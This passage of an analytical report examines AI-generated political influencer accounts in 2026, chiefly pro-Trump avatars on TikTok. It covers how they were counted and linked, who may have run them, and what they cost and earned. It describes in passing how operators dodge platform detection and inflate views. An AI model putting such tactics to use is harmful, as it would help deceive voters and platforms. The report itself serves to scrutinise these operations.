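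Repeated scripts also appeared in videos of supposed soldiers and veterans from other countries. NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?* reported a BBC finding that hundreds of clips of Iranian women in uniform followed coordinated scripts. Those clips also had a simpler flaw, because Iran does not allow women in combat roles. In July, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a TikTok account with 29 videos of supposed British veterans who all used the same phrases. The audio tracks shared a name although the voices differed, and a search by sound returned only one match. Lead Stories suspected that the operator had given the tracks the same name to avoid detection.

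Some of the accounts PolitiFact reported on also sold something, or appeared to. In one video, a weeping soldier stopped to promote a "shop link" that didn't exist. "Brave Marine", a Facebook page with 31,000 followers, linked to a site with maritime job listings. Investigators had previously connected the phone number in the site's registration to fraud. Schiff thought many such accounts were motivated by money. But similar images could also serve a government at war. *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, by Cyabra, a company that sells detection services, describes 47 inauthentic accounts that spread anti-American stories in March, including scenes of American soldiers in distress.

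TikTok, Facebook and YouTube removed the accounts that PolitiFact asked them about, and Facebook said the pages it removed had not been earning money through the platform. New accounts took their place, including "America's Honor", a Facebook page that started posting in July and had over 113,000 followers when Wilkins (2026) examined it in October in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*. In one of the page's videos, a soldier at a hilltop outpost asks viewers not to scroll past.

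## April 2026: how the pro-Trump accounts were found and counted

On 18 April 2026, two days after PolitiFact published its study of the crying soldiers, The New York Times printed Hsu's investigation, with a much larger count of invented people. It opens with three TikTok videos in which a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each tell the viewer, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." According to the Times article in The Star, all three had the caption "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", with the same missing space.

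### Three separate counts

In January, the newspaper began tracking AI-generated TikTok posts that promoted Trump's movement. By April, it had found at least 304 accounts sharing them. GRAIL found "another dozen" on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Eric Nelson, an investigations analyst at Alethea, a company that helps clients deal with online threats, found nine more on YouTube.

| Who counted | Platforms | Accounts | Share of all 325 |
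|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | TikTok | At least 304 | 93.5% |
| GRAIL | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook | About 12 | 3.7% |
| Eric Nelson, Alethea | YouTube | 9 | 2.8% |

GRAIL therefore found about 4% of the accounts. If "a dozen" loosely meant ten or fourteen, the share would be between 3% and a little over 4%. It is wrong to say that Purdue researchers found hundreds of fake Trump supporters, because the newspaper found most of them.

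The sum of 325 is useful only for that comparison. It isn't an estimate of how many such accounts existed, because the three parties searched different places and none has published a full method. The nine YouTube accounts don't show that YouTube had fewer avatars than TikTok, since Nelson may have spent less time looking than the reporters did. Alethea mentions "several additional" accounts in its short statement but doesn't explain how Nelson found them.

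The word "another" suggests that GRAIL's accounts were not among the 304, but outsiders cannot check for overlap without the lists. Some of the 304 had disappeared by the time the article came out. The figure is a running total of accounts reporters had seen since January, so fewer would have been online on any given day.

A count from Canada is better documented. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) covers 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted divisive videos about the US-Canada trade war. Their operators used footage of real influencers rather than invented people, and changed the voices and redrew the lips with AI. Steel's team found the accounts by tracing the same format, titles, captions and typing errors from one account to the next. The report gives the collection dates, 7 August to 4 November 2026, and the number of videos, 3,201.

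Under that tracing rule, each of the 293 accounts resembled others in the set. The Times seems to have required only that an account share AI-generated posts promoting Trump's movement, so some of its 304 accounts may have had no connection with the rest. Alethea's statement refers to "the network", as if there were only one. The Times more cautiously describes several clusters and says many of the accounts were clearly linked.

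### What connected the accounts

The Times based that description on shared wording, pictures, profile photos and sound effects. Some characters appeared on several accounts, including a blonde in braids on a farm, a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses.

Earlier research on TikTok helps show how much such signs are worth. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) analysed about 793,000 videos posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024, before the presidential election. They connected users who behaved alike, gave less weight to common behaviour, and kept only the users with the strongest connections. One resulting cluster had 68 accounts, all with usernames beginning with the same presidential candidate's name. The accounts used identical hashtags in the same order, posted within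 five minutes of one another and put the same watermark on their videos. Any one of these matches might be a coincidence, but Luceri and colleagues became more confident of coordination when several appeared together.

Matching speech is weak evidence by itself, because TikTok encourages people to imitate each other. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) warn in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* that users often pick the same popular audio track for videos on unrelated subjects, so software that looks for shared audio will connect strangers. When Luceri and colleagues compared video transcripts, the clusters were too large to be useful because so many users had reposted the same rallies and news clips. The line about making a friend could have spread in a similar way, if one operator copied another's successful video.

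The caption is better evidence because someone retyping it would probably have added the missing space or made a different mistake, so the operators most likely pasted it from a common text. The longer version of the article in The New York Times also describes ten accounts that, over one week in spring, posted videos of women in military fatigues who all said, "If this offends — you good — keep scrolling," with the same unnatural pauses. This suggests that the accounts used one recording or fed one script to the same voice software.

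Even so, a common script doesn't prove that one person ran the accounts. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a video business whose "ghost creators" reached millions of viewers with nearly identical attacks on Democrats. Those videos used paid human actors, but operators of avatars could also get their scripts from a supplier or from each other.

In the most distinctive match, at least 13 accounts had the bio "Republican&Proud Of you support Trump let me know", followed by the same row of flags and hearts. Two people are unlikely to have written that sentence independently, with "Of" instead of "If". But if all 13 accounts were among the Times's 304, they made up only about 4% of them. A single operator could have created the 13 accounts, or several people could have copied a profile that seemed to work.

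A shared avatar shows that operators used the same pictures or software, but it doesn't prove that their accounts belong to one network. In July, Graphika analysts Sadek and Turner found one AI persona on 154 channels and still could not confirm that the accounts they had collected belonged to a single network. They concluded only that the accounts likely shared a system for producing content.

A similar look is even weaker evidence of a common operator. A medical student in India, who uses the pseudonym Sam, created the Trump-supporting nurse "Emily Hart" with Google's Gemini. In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, Sam explained that the software often got her hair and eyes wrong, so he covered them with a MAGA cap and sunglasses. Other people using the same software would have had the same reason to do so. The hat and sunglasses on the Times's third character are therefore poor evidence,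 although her recurring face is somewhat better.

An investigator who relied on matching faces could also mistake one account's avatar for several characters. The Times followed one account from early February, when its avatar was a brown-eyed brunette in a car. Over 37 videos the avatar changed six times, and at one point she had blonde hair and blue eyes. Jackson Schiff suggested that some operators were making small changes like these to reach particular audiences.

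Several of the accounts followed one another. An operator might arrange this to give new accounts an audience, but pro-Trump avatars also offered to follow anyone who supported Trump, so two avatars with unrelated operators could end up following each other. Real partisans have also traded follows. In *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter*, Torres-Lugo, Yang and Menczer (2020) studied "follow trains", posts listing like-minded accounts for others to follow. Among the accounts these posts promoted most heavily, the median increase in daily follower growth was sixfold.

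Most of the accounts claimed to come from American states, but their captions misspelled Trump's title as "presidont" and included the phrase "sharing you the truth". Such mistakes make the claimed origin doubtful, particularly when they recur across many accounts. They aren't enough to identify a country, and they are even weaker evidence of who was paying, because a contractor can work for a client anywhere. Good English doesn't prove an American origin either, since Sam, who was in northern India, posted fluent captions about abortion and immigration.

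Timing is better evidence of location. Steel concluded that the Canadian trade-war network almost certainly operated from outside North America, because its posting and registration times didn't fit the continent's time zones and its activity dropped during the night in East and Southeast Asia. The Times article includes no such analysis. It reports that nearly all the accounts' first visible videos were less than a year old, but an operator can delete older videos, so the accounts may be older than they appear.

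The signs are good evidence that groups of accounts within the 304 got their scripts and avatars from common sources. They don't show how many groups there were or how many accounts belonged to none, so the 304 accounts could have come from three operators or a hundred. TikTok, which has far more information than reporters do, reviewed the accounts and attributed them to spammers.

### The avatar that Trump reposted

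Trump posted a video of one of the avatars on his platform, Truth Social, according to the AFP report in The Star. The avatar, a platinum blonde, made unfounded claims about California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and had more than 51,000 TikTok followers by April.

Her first two posts appeared on 15 January, and in both she spoke with a heavy foreign accent. The next day she had an American one. Since she is an avatar, the obvious explanation is that the operator chose a different voice. The first accent isn't good evidence of the operator's nationality, since it may have come from a software setting. But someone decided within a day that she needed to sound American, which suggests that the operator wanted viewers to take her for a real American rather than an obvious cartoon.

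The video was probably one that Trump shared on a Wednesday night in late January. The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree* describes an AI-generated blonde newscaster who claimed that Newsom was being "pushed to resign" over a scheme to launder money for Mexican drug cartels. The article doesn't name the account, so the identification is based on her hair, her subject and the date. If the identification is right, Trump shared the avatar's video about two weeks after her first post.

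The repost is weak evidence that her operator had any connection with Trump. Newsom's office counted 56 posts by the president in one hour that night, and someone sharing that much material could easily repost an avatar's clip by chance. The posts included another AI-generated clip, which falsely claimed that Walmart was closing most of its California stores. Tani (2026), in *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, traced the Walmart story to a YouTube channel called @MeganWright62, which mostly posted AI-generated videos about businesses leaving California and shops running out of food.

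The effect could still have been large for the operator. The Daily Beast put Trump's Truth Social following at 11.6 million, more than 200 times the 51,000 followers the avatar had on TikTok in April. Some of her followers may have found her because of him, in which case her count partly reflects his popularity.

### Followers and views

The Times reported that several of the accounts had more than 35,000 followers and some posts had more than 500,000 views. These figures describe the most successful accounts and posts. The article gives no total or average, so readers can't work out the 304 accounts' combined views.

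The average views per video could be much lower. Steel counted 22.1 million plays for the trade-war network's 3,201 videos, or about 6,900 per video. One invented story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump, accounted for 5.1 million of those plays. If the pro-Trump avatars' views were as uneven, a few of their videos reached a large audience and most reached a small one.

The Times warned that bots might have inflated engagement with the avatars. In the 2024 data, Luceri and colleagues noticed unusually high follower counts on some coordinated accounts and suspected that the operators had bought followers. Operators can also raise the numbers without bots. Sam told KQED that he inserted a picture of Emily Hart in a swimsuit into a short video for a fraction of a second, and men replayed the video four, five or six times to catch it. Instagram's software apparently treated the replays as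 a sign of quality, and videos of this kind got between 10,000 and 50,000 views, compared with 200 or 300 for his usual posts. Replays can therefore push view counts well above the number of people watching, and those people may not have noticed the politics.

Comments are better evidence of what viewers believed. Researchers told the Times that many commenters seemed to think the avatars were real people. But most viewers never comment, and those who recognize an avatar as fake may scroll past. Some commenters may also have been bots. The comments support the claim that the avatars fooled a good number of people, but they don't show what share of the audience was fooled.

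### Did most of the lab's accounts support Trump?

The claim that most of GRAIL's accounts promoted Trump comes from Utah Public Radio's 14 May report. The lab had a dozen accounts, so "most" could mean as few as seven. If the lab had drawn the dozen at random from all political AI influencers, seven pro-Trump accounts would give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 85% for the true pro-Trump share. Even if all twelve supported Trump, the true share could be as low as about 74%. Both estimates assume random sampling, which no report suggests the lab used.

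The April and May reports may also describe different sets of accounts. The Times mentioned the lab's dozen in addition to its own 304 in an article about pro-Trump avatars, which implies that all twelve were pro-Trump. "The majority" in the Utah report implies that some were not. Both could be correct if the lab had collected more accounts in the meantime, and the report's phrase "so far" fits this. The reporter may also have paraphrased the lab loosely. AFP wrote only "numerous" in May, and Purdue's own digest of April's press coverage quotes Jackson Schiff without giving a number.

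None of these reports gives the lab's search rule or mentions a sampling frame, the full list or pool from which a researcher draws a sample. The known part of the newspaper's rule is that its reporters tracked posts promoting Trump's movement, so they would have left out an avatar that praised Kamala Harris, however many followers it had. The 304 accounts therefore aren't evidence that AI influencers in general favoured Trump.

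Neither The New York Times nor the researchers it consulted found any similar left-leaning networks, and Nelson told the paper, "This really is the first time I have seen something like this." People who look for fake accounts professionally would have had good reason to mention a Democratic equivalent if they had found one, but it is unknown how hard they looked.

The anti-Trump AI accounts AFP reported on don't contradict this. The Facebook page that put the president on a tricycle also showed him fleeing a mob armed with swords, according to The Star. It mocked Trump but did not invent Democrats, so a count of only invented supporters would leave it out. Counting every partisan account that used AI would include the page and give a less lopsided result from the same platforms.

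### Three explanations for the imbalance

There may really have been more pro-Trump avatars. Studies of other AI content that treated both sides alike support this possibility. Livernoche and colleagues ran the same detector over images from 187,778 posts about Canada's 2025 election. It flagged 9.2% of the images shared by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those shared by left-leaning accounts. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) examined posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election and found that the heaviest spreaders of AI-generated content were more likely to lean right. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compared people who had posted misleading content. Those whose posts were AI-generated scored 0.274 on a scale where higher means more conservative, while the rest scored 0.192.

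American campaigns showed a similar difference. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported a survey in which 64% of Republican political consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI at work every day. The Democratic Party had mostly kept AI out of its ads. By October the Republican side had produced more than 80% of the AI-generated ads in the midterms, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

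The campaign figures are less relevant than they seem, because consultants' habits may differ from those of the anonymous people, some of them abroad, who run avatars. The studies of ordinary accounts are more relevant, but none of them counted AI influencers.

The second possible explanation is a more receptive audience. Sam tried a liberal version of Emily Hart, with dyed red hair, a nose ring and posts from a fashionable part of Brooklyn, but she attracted little interest. He told WIRED, as quoted by ThePrint, that Democrats recognise AI slop and respond to it less. But Ej Dickson, who interviewed him for WIRED, told KQED that the liberal character was less developed than Emily. Dickson also thought that the online MAGA movement had a much stronger visual style, which would make a supporter easier to portray. A single attempt by a man who held Trump's supporters in contempt is poor evidence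 that they are easier to fool.

It is better evidence of how operators choose a side. If people like Sam believe that conservatives respond more, they will make more conservative avatars, even if the belief is wrong. A receptive audience would then be one cause of a real imbalance. It could also make the imbalance look larger to researchers than it is, because recommendation feeds rarely show accounts that fail to attract viewers. If operators launched 100 avatars for each party and only the Republican ones caught on, someone scrolling through TikTok might conclude that nobody had made any Democratic ones.

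Operators who want attention or money can also change sides. One of the clusters that Luceri and colleagues found in 2024 advertised both Republican and Democratic merchandise, with the same person appearing in every video. Alethea's *PromptPasta* describes a network on X that had praised Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary. In May and June 2025, about 140 of its accounts began posting about the controversy over the administration's handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI* reports on hundreds of Facebook spam pages that posted AI-generated images against data centres, adapted to each state. The pro-Trump majority of spring 2026 may therefore have reflected what was drawing comments at the time.

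The remaining explanation is that people found pro-Trump avatars because they were looking for them. This is true of the Times's 304, because the newspaper set out to track such content. Similarly, Democratic Governor Newsom's staff told Tani that they had worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts, many with false or misleading AI-generated content about Newsom and California. A governor's staff would naturally find attacks on the governor, so their total can't show how many AI accounts attacked Republicans.

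A search can become biased even if the researcher starts without a preference, because someone who watches several pro-Trump avatars to the end will get more of them in the recommendation feed. The lab guards against this in the PDID by using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts, but no report mentions whether it did the same for the avatars.

Most likely, pro-Trump avatars did outnumber the others, and the searches made the imbalance look larger than it was. Studies with neutral samples also point to an imbalance in that direction, and the experienced investigators the Times consulted knew of no left-leaning equivalent. But nobody has the figures to say whether the ratio was two to one or fifty to one.

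### What a representative sample would need

To measure that ratio, a researcher would first need a definition that treats the parties alike. It would count both an invented Democrat and an invented Republican, for example, but not a page of cartoons about either party's leaders. The researcher would then need a neutral way to collect posts.

Wohlert and colleagues provide a model from Germany. They took the main hashtag of each of nine parties and collected 24,463 videos that used at least one of them in the two weeks before the June 2024 European Parliament election. Other researchers can repeat the procedure, and it doesn't depend on a guess about which party has more fakes. An American version could use matching sets of Republican and Democratic hashtags.

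Searching by hashtag alone would miss some avatars, though. Luceri and colleagues found a cluster of accounts promoting a presidential candidate that used no hashtags, possibly to avoid moderation. Researchers could look for such accounts by recording what the platforms recommend to test accounts with different political leanings. Better still, a platform could give researchers a random sample of all accounts that post about American politics.

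The sample would have to be large. If one in 1,000 such accounts were an AI influencer, a random sample of 100,000 accounts would contain about 100 of them. If the detection software wrongly flagged 1% of real people, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, ten for each AI influencer. People would have to check every flagged account by hand. If 70 of the 100 confirmed AI influencers were pro-Trump, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

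Even that margin is valid only if the accounts are independent of one another. If five operators ran all 100, the sample would reflect the choices of five people, and the result could change greatly if one of them switched sides. Researchers would need to report clusters of linked accounts as well as individual accounts, using several signs of linkage to identify the clusters.

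## April and May 2026: who made the accounts and what they were for

Nobody has publicly identified the people who ran the pro-Trump avatars. Experts The New York Times consulted in April thought the avatars could be the work of a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation or somebody's experiment, but found it hard to tell which, according to The Star. AFP couldn't say who was behind them in May either. Those who did offer an explanation had seen different evidence, and some had a stake in the answer.

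### Spam or a covert influence operation

TikTok, which had the most information, reviewed the 304 accounts on the Times's list. It reported "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that spammers were using the accounts to collect engagement. It was already removing the accounts. The review didn't cover GRAIL's dozen accounts or the nine on YouTube, which said it was checking its own channels.

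How much the finding means depends on how TikTok defines a covert influence operation. Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, says the company's investigators look for accounts that coordinate, for example by sharing an operator or devices. The accounts also mislead people, perhaps with a false location or a fake persona, and try to manipulate public debate to change what a community believes or decides.

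Some of the 304 accounts seem to meet the tests of coordination and deception, because they shared captions and presented invented people as Americans. Whether the operators were trying to manipulate public debate depends on their motives. Pegum explains that people often use elections to drive engagement for personal profit, and that TikTok treats these cases separately unless they meet the criteria for covert influence. TikTok's verdict is therefore largely a judgement that the operators wanted money. It doesn't mean that the accounts were unconnected or had no political effect.

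TikTok's rules could support a harsher reading. Its *Terms of Service Report* (2026), submitted to California's attorney general on 1 April, includes the guidelines then in force. Under covert influence, they ban accounts from "coordinating secretly to promote a candidate or political issue". Two avatars with one hidden operator and the same pro-Trump script would seem to fit, even if the operator's motive was money. But the guidelines also define covert influence as an attempt to influence public discussion "strategically", which may not describe someone who only wants to sell caps.

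Spam is also much more common than covert influence. TikTok had removed over 70,000 accounts for covert influence in 2024 by early December, but it had stopped more than 700 million fake accounts from being created in the first six months alone. Many of those were probably automated sign-ups that would never have posted a video, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but a random fake account is still far more likely to belong to a spammer. Pegum adds that covert networks work hard to hide their connections, but the avatars' operators had left the same typing errors on account after account.

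None of this rules out a paying client. TikTok can see which phones and logins an account uses, but it can't see a bank transfer from a political donor to a marketing firm. If the firm ran its avatars on the phones it normally used to advertise other products, the accounts would look like spam. TikTok does sometimes find evidence elsewhere, as in September 2024, when it removed 42 accounts that discussed German politics and coordinated through an outside messaging service. For the 304 accounts, the Times printed the company's conclusion without any underlying data, so outsiders can't judge how far the review went. TikTok also had a reason to prefer a finding of spam, because a covert operation before an election would have been more embarrassing.

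### Politics as a means or an end

Andrew Yoon of CivAI told the Times that the makers seemed to want to give viewers a false sense of what the majority thought, partly because there were so many videos. But a spammer would also post many videos, since each one costs little to make and only a few will succeed, so the quantity fits TikTok's explanation equally well.

GRAIL's Daniel Schiff put more weight on money. He told AFP in May that many of the avatars' operators were using politics "as a means rather than an end", and that he expected profit to be the main reason for creating synthetic influencers as the election approached. The AFP report in The Star gives one example of an avatar with something to sell, but neither AFP nor Schiff said how many of the lab's accounts were selling anything. His view is an expert's impression of a small collection, but it adds to TikTok's finding because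 the lab had apparently been looking at different accounts. Sadek and Turner also suspected that some of the AI personas they studied that summer were there to make money, though they could not identify the operators.

The Republican National Committee had an obvious possible motive, but its communications director, Zach Parkinson, told the Times that it was not involved. He also said Republican campaigns should use every tool available, including AI. The denial is weak evidence, because a committee that had secretly paid for the accounts would probably have denied it too. It also covers only the committee, and a candidate's campaign, an outside group or a wealthy supporter could have hired someone without telling the party. No one has produced evidence that any of them did.

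There was at least a market for such work. The startup Doublespeed runs large numbers of synthetic influencers for advertisers. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder, told the Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had approached the company, and that it had turned them down on moral grounds. He said many other companies were accepting political contracts, and that those contracts were bigger. Lakhani didn't name the companies or connect them to the pro-Trump avatars, and he had an interest in making his firm look scrupulous.

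Most of the accounts were probably made to earn money. TikTok and Schiff reached that conclusion from different material, and reporters had found pro-Trump avatars being used to sell things. Some of the other accounts may have been paid political work. Foreign government involvement has the least public evidence of the three explanations, since a spammer working abroad would be just as likely to write the accounts' stilted English.

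### Why a profitable account can still be political

An avatar made to sell flags can still have a political effect on viewers by adding to the illusion of consensus that Yoon described. *AI Slop* (2026), published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), makes this argument about AI-generated content generally. Its examples include Geeth Sooriyapura, a Sri Lankan influencer who set up a network of Facebook pages to earn revenue from advertising and traffic. The pages posted Islamophobic AI-generated material for British audiences. EDMO argues that posts like these can reinforce prejudice and affect elections, perhaps without anyone intending it.

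Money also influences what an avatar says. Sam, Emily Hart's creator, told KQED that he didn't share her opinions. He found that divisive captions brought more engagement, so he wrote more of them. An operator who writes for engagement can end up producing much the same material as a committed propagandist.

Some of Sam's customers were paying partly for the politics. He told paying subscribers that Emily was AI-generated, and two or three replied that they had guessed but would support her anyway because she supported Trump. That is only a few people, and Sam is the only source, but removing the politics might have cost him money.

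An account can also have both commercial and political motives from the start, so classifying every account as either business or propaganda would be inaccurate. For example, a sincere Trump supporter might sell hats through an avatar, or a political client might hire a spammer who already has an audience.

### How engagement becomes income

The business begins by asking viewers for something small. The woman in the red cap in AFP's report, for example, offered to follow Trump voters who commented. Commenting takes a viewer a few seconds, and following back takes the operator almost no effort.

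The comments then widen the post's reach. TikTok's guidelines are supposed to prevent this by making posts with "like-for-like" promises, or false incentives for following, ineligible for the For You feed, the platform's main stream of recommendations. A promise to follow back may be sincere, so a moderator would have to decide whether the rule covered it. If a post with such an offer stays eligible, the account can grow suddenly. Sam said that Emily Hart took three weeks to gain her first 1,000 followers on Instagram and had 14,000 or 15,000 a week later.

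To make money from an account's followers, the operator then has to send them somewhere they can spend it, often through a link in the bio, the short description at the top of a profile. AFP found a pro-Trump AI influencer on Instagram whose bio led to a website selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. This was a different account from the TikTok one with the woman in the cap, and AFP did not report any sales.

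A video can make money even if very few viewers respond. As a hypothetical example, suppose it gets 500,000 views, as the most successful pro-Trump posts did, and 1% of those views lead to a visit to the profile. If 1% of those 5,000 visitors click on the link, 50 people reach the shop. The shop still makes $500 in sales if only one of them buys a $500 picture.

Most videos do much worse. The Canadian trade-war network averaged about 6,900 views a video. With that average and the same invented rates, the operator would need about 72 videos to sell one picture. That could still be profitable if each video cost only a few dollars, although the operator would also have to pay for printing and delivery. Few visitors would choose the most expensive picture, but cheaper goods might sell more often.

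Sam made money by selling MAGA clothing and subscriptions to Emily's page on Fanvue, according to The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer*. Jessica Foster's operator also moved to Fanvue, a subscription site. Emily's subscribers paid to unlock messages and sometimes tipped $10 or $20, which surprised Sam, who said he had never seen anyone tip in India. He had first tried an Indian avatar and changed her nationality partly because Americans were more willing to pay.

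Sam's total earnings are uncertain. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) puts them at a "few thousand dollars a month", while KQED reported that he made a few thousand dollars within days of opening the Fanvue page. Both figures could be right if the first days were unusually good. Either would have been a large sum for him, since he told KQED that a typical student job, at four hours a day, paid barely $100 a month. His experience is a poor guide to the average operator's income, because people whose avatars fail are rarely interviewed.

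An avatar with no shop may still be meant to make money. Some of the 304 accounts used the caption "follow me first if like my live", which seems to refer to livestreams. Viewers of a TikTok livestream can buy gifts for the host, who can convert them into money, though nobody has reported that these accounts received any gifts. Other operators build an audience first and decide how to use it later. EDMO describes a Facebook page that was created in 2022, renamed several times and eventually filled with heartwarming, mostly invented stories about Malta. It had gained over 23,000 followers, whom the owner could later scam or use to earn the platform's payments for popular posts.

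People also make money from the account operators. EDMO quotes the journalist Jack Brewster, who describes an industry of "coaches selling the course", account operators and software makers. A shared course could explain the matching scripts on some of the pro-Trump accounts, but no one has found such a course.

### The avatar that changed six times

The account whose avatar changed six times posted 37 videos between early February and mid-April, about one every two days. If each change produced a new look, the avatar had seven looks, each used in about five videos on average.

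The Times used this account to illustrate Kaylyn Jackson Schiff's suggestion about targeting, but did not quote her as saying that targeting explained it. Advertisers do show different faces to different groups, but a single account is poorly suited to this. All the versions appear on the same page, and the operator of an ordinary post can't choose to send the blonde to one group and the brunette to another. The recommendation software might find a different audience for each, but running several accounts at once would work better.

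Targeting makes more sense across accounts. An operator might hope that the blonde on the farm, the woman in the wheelchair and the other recurring characters would each appeal to different viewers. But an operator who only asked the software for variety could get the same range of characters.

Trial and error would fit the single account better. The operator would post a few videos with one face, check the views and try another. Sam did roughly this when he replaced his Indian avatar with an American one and later tested a liberal one. If the operator of the changing avatar was doing the same, the face should tend to change after disappointing videos and stay after successful ones. Five videos would be too few to learn much because views vary so widely between videos, but the operator might not realise this.

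The changes could also help the operator get past TikTok's software. TikTok uses "similarity detection" to find identical or nearly identical copies of material that breaks its rules, and it keeps reused material with nothing new in it out of the For You feed. A new face could make a video with an old script pass as new. But TikTok also checks audio and text, so changing someone's hair would hide only some of the reuse. Operators who were seriously worried about detection would probably not have left the same misspelt captions on several accounts. This explanation would be stronger if the face changed soon after TikTok had removed a video or restricted the account.

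The changes may also have been unplanned. An operator who writes a new description for every video, without giving the software a reference picture, may get a slightly different woman each time. Eye colour is easy to leave out. For this account, carelessness or trial and error seems more likely than targeting, but the Times didn't publish the date of each change or the views for each video. A researcher could use that data to check whether the operator dropped unpopular faces, but would also need TikTok's figures on who saw each version to test for targeting.

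### What the posts cost

Lakhani estimated that each pro-Trump avatar post cost $1 to $3 to generate. At that price, the 37 videos from the changing avatar cost $37 to $111. If all 304 accounts on the Times's list had posted 37 videos each, the 11,248 videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000.

The larger figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what anyone spent. The Times gave a video count for only this account, and others may have posted far more or far fewer. Operators also reused material, and a video posted on ten accounts has to be generated only once.

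The price comes from Lakhani, who knows the market but also sells AI-generated influencers and benefits if customers think they are cheap. Doublespeed's website advertises that one person can do the work of a 30-person team for $4,000, or 10% of the $40,000 the team used to cost. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reports that the company offers to create posts in bulk and publish them through thousands of accounts, which clearly violates the platforms' rules.

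Generating a video is only part of the expense. Somebody also has to open the accounts, post the videos and replace accounts that the platforms remove. Doublespeed does this with a phone farm, a large set of centrally controlled smartphones, so that the posts appear to come from ordinary users. According to Futurism's *Spam as Service*, clients pay $1,500 to $7,500 a month for access. Over the two and a half months that the Times watched the changing avatar, that would total $3,750 to $18,750. There is no evidence that any of the pro-Trump operators rented such a service.

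A patient amateur can avoid most of these costs. Sam told WIRED that he spent 30 to 50 minutes a day on Emily Hart. He said student jobs in India paid about a dollar an hour, so he was giving up less than a dollar in wages each day.

The low price makes it harder to work out who was responsible. When a campaign needed a studio and a cast, the expense would have ruled out most pranksters and small traders. At $111 for ten weeks of videos, an operator could recover the cost by selling one expensive picture. A political client or a foreign agency could pay for all 304 accounts with less than the price of a new car.

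### Records that would settle authorship

Because shared captions and faces can't identify an operator, investigators would need private records to find out who was behind the avatars, and why.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login data | The platforms | Where and when someone used each account | Software can disguise a user's location |
| Device data | The platforms | Which accounts shared a phone | One phone farm may serve many clients |
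| Payment records | Banks, shops, subscription sites | Who received the money and who paid for the work | A front company may hide the client |
| Messages and contracts | Operators and their clients | What the client asked for | People may give orders by phone |

Payment records would be the most useful evidence of motive. If money came only from customers buying pictures, the motive was commercial. A monthly fee from a political group would point to a campaign, even if the operator also sold pictures. Login and device data are better for working out how many operators there were.

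404 Media reported in *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* that a hacker broke into Doublespeed, gained control of more than 1,000 smartphones, and could see from internal records which products the company's AI-generated accounts were promoting. Viewers often could not have learned this from the videos, because the accounts did not disclose that the posts were advertisements.

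Law enforcement can obtain such records legally. In 2024 about thirty FBI agents searched the home of Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, the Canadian couple who led the political media company Tenet Media. The agents seized their devices, and the authorities froze their bank accounts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The same day, the US attorney general announced an indictment alleging that Russia had secretly been running the company, a link that the founders' nationality would not have revealed.

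No one has published comparable records for the pro-Trump avatars. Reporters can do a little investigating without a warrant, as Craig Silverman did when he subscribed to Jessica Foster's paid page. A receipt for even the cheapest picture from the MAGA art shop might include a company's name.

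## May 2026: the lab's warnings to voters and the evidence for them

In May 2026, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff spoke to Utah Public Radio mostly about what voters should watch for, rather than who had made the avatars. She warned that operators craft these posts to be especially engaging and that realistic fakes are hard to tell from real images. She added that social media has no single standard for identifying synthetic content. She told voters to look out for flattering fakes as well as attacks, because positive content may be meant to draw them "toward a cause, to an individual, to a campaign".

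She advised people who feel intrigued or enraged by a post to ask which preferences or political bias it promotes. If possible, she said, they should also check whether the source is credible and look for other evidence before accepting the post.

Daniel Schiff had raised a further problem in March, saying in the Guardian's *AI images of people* that fakes were blurring the line between political cartoons and reality, and that the images or the stories behind them "feel true" to many people. Experts in the article said that sexualised pictures of women in camouflage can help idealise a politician such as Trump even when viewers know the women are fake. If they are right, being able to spot every avatar would not fully protect a voter.

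### Four possible effects on a viewer

The warnings cover several kinds of harm, and a study of one kind may be poor evidence about another. The table separates four kinds, using Dana, the imaginary Republican nurse from Ohio, as the example.

| Effect | What happens to Dana's viewer | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Being fooled about a person's existence | Believes Dana is a real nurse | Ask whether the woman in the video is real |
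| Misjudging how common a view is | Sees Dana and a dozen similar avatars, then overestimates how many nurses vote Republican | Ask for an estimate and compare it with a poll |
| Changing an opinion | Likes the Republican Party more than before | Ask about the party before and after the video |
| Changing a vote | Switches parties, or votes instead of staying at home | Compare the votes of people who did and didn't see the videos |

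Each effect can occur without the others. A committed Republican might believe Dana is real without changing any opinions, and someone who knows she is synthetic might still come to like the party more.

### Are the avatars especially engaging?

The operators clearly wanted engagement, since they asked viewers to comment and offered to follow them back. It is less clear that invented people hold attention better than real ones. Most of the relevant research comes from marketing, where companies have advertised with digital characters for years. *Artificial influencers, artificial designs?*, a review of 157 experiments, describes such characters as highly effective at promoting products, brands, opinions and behaviours.

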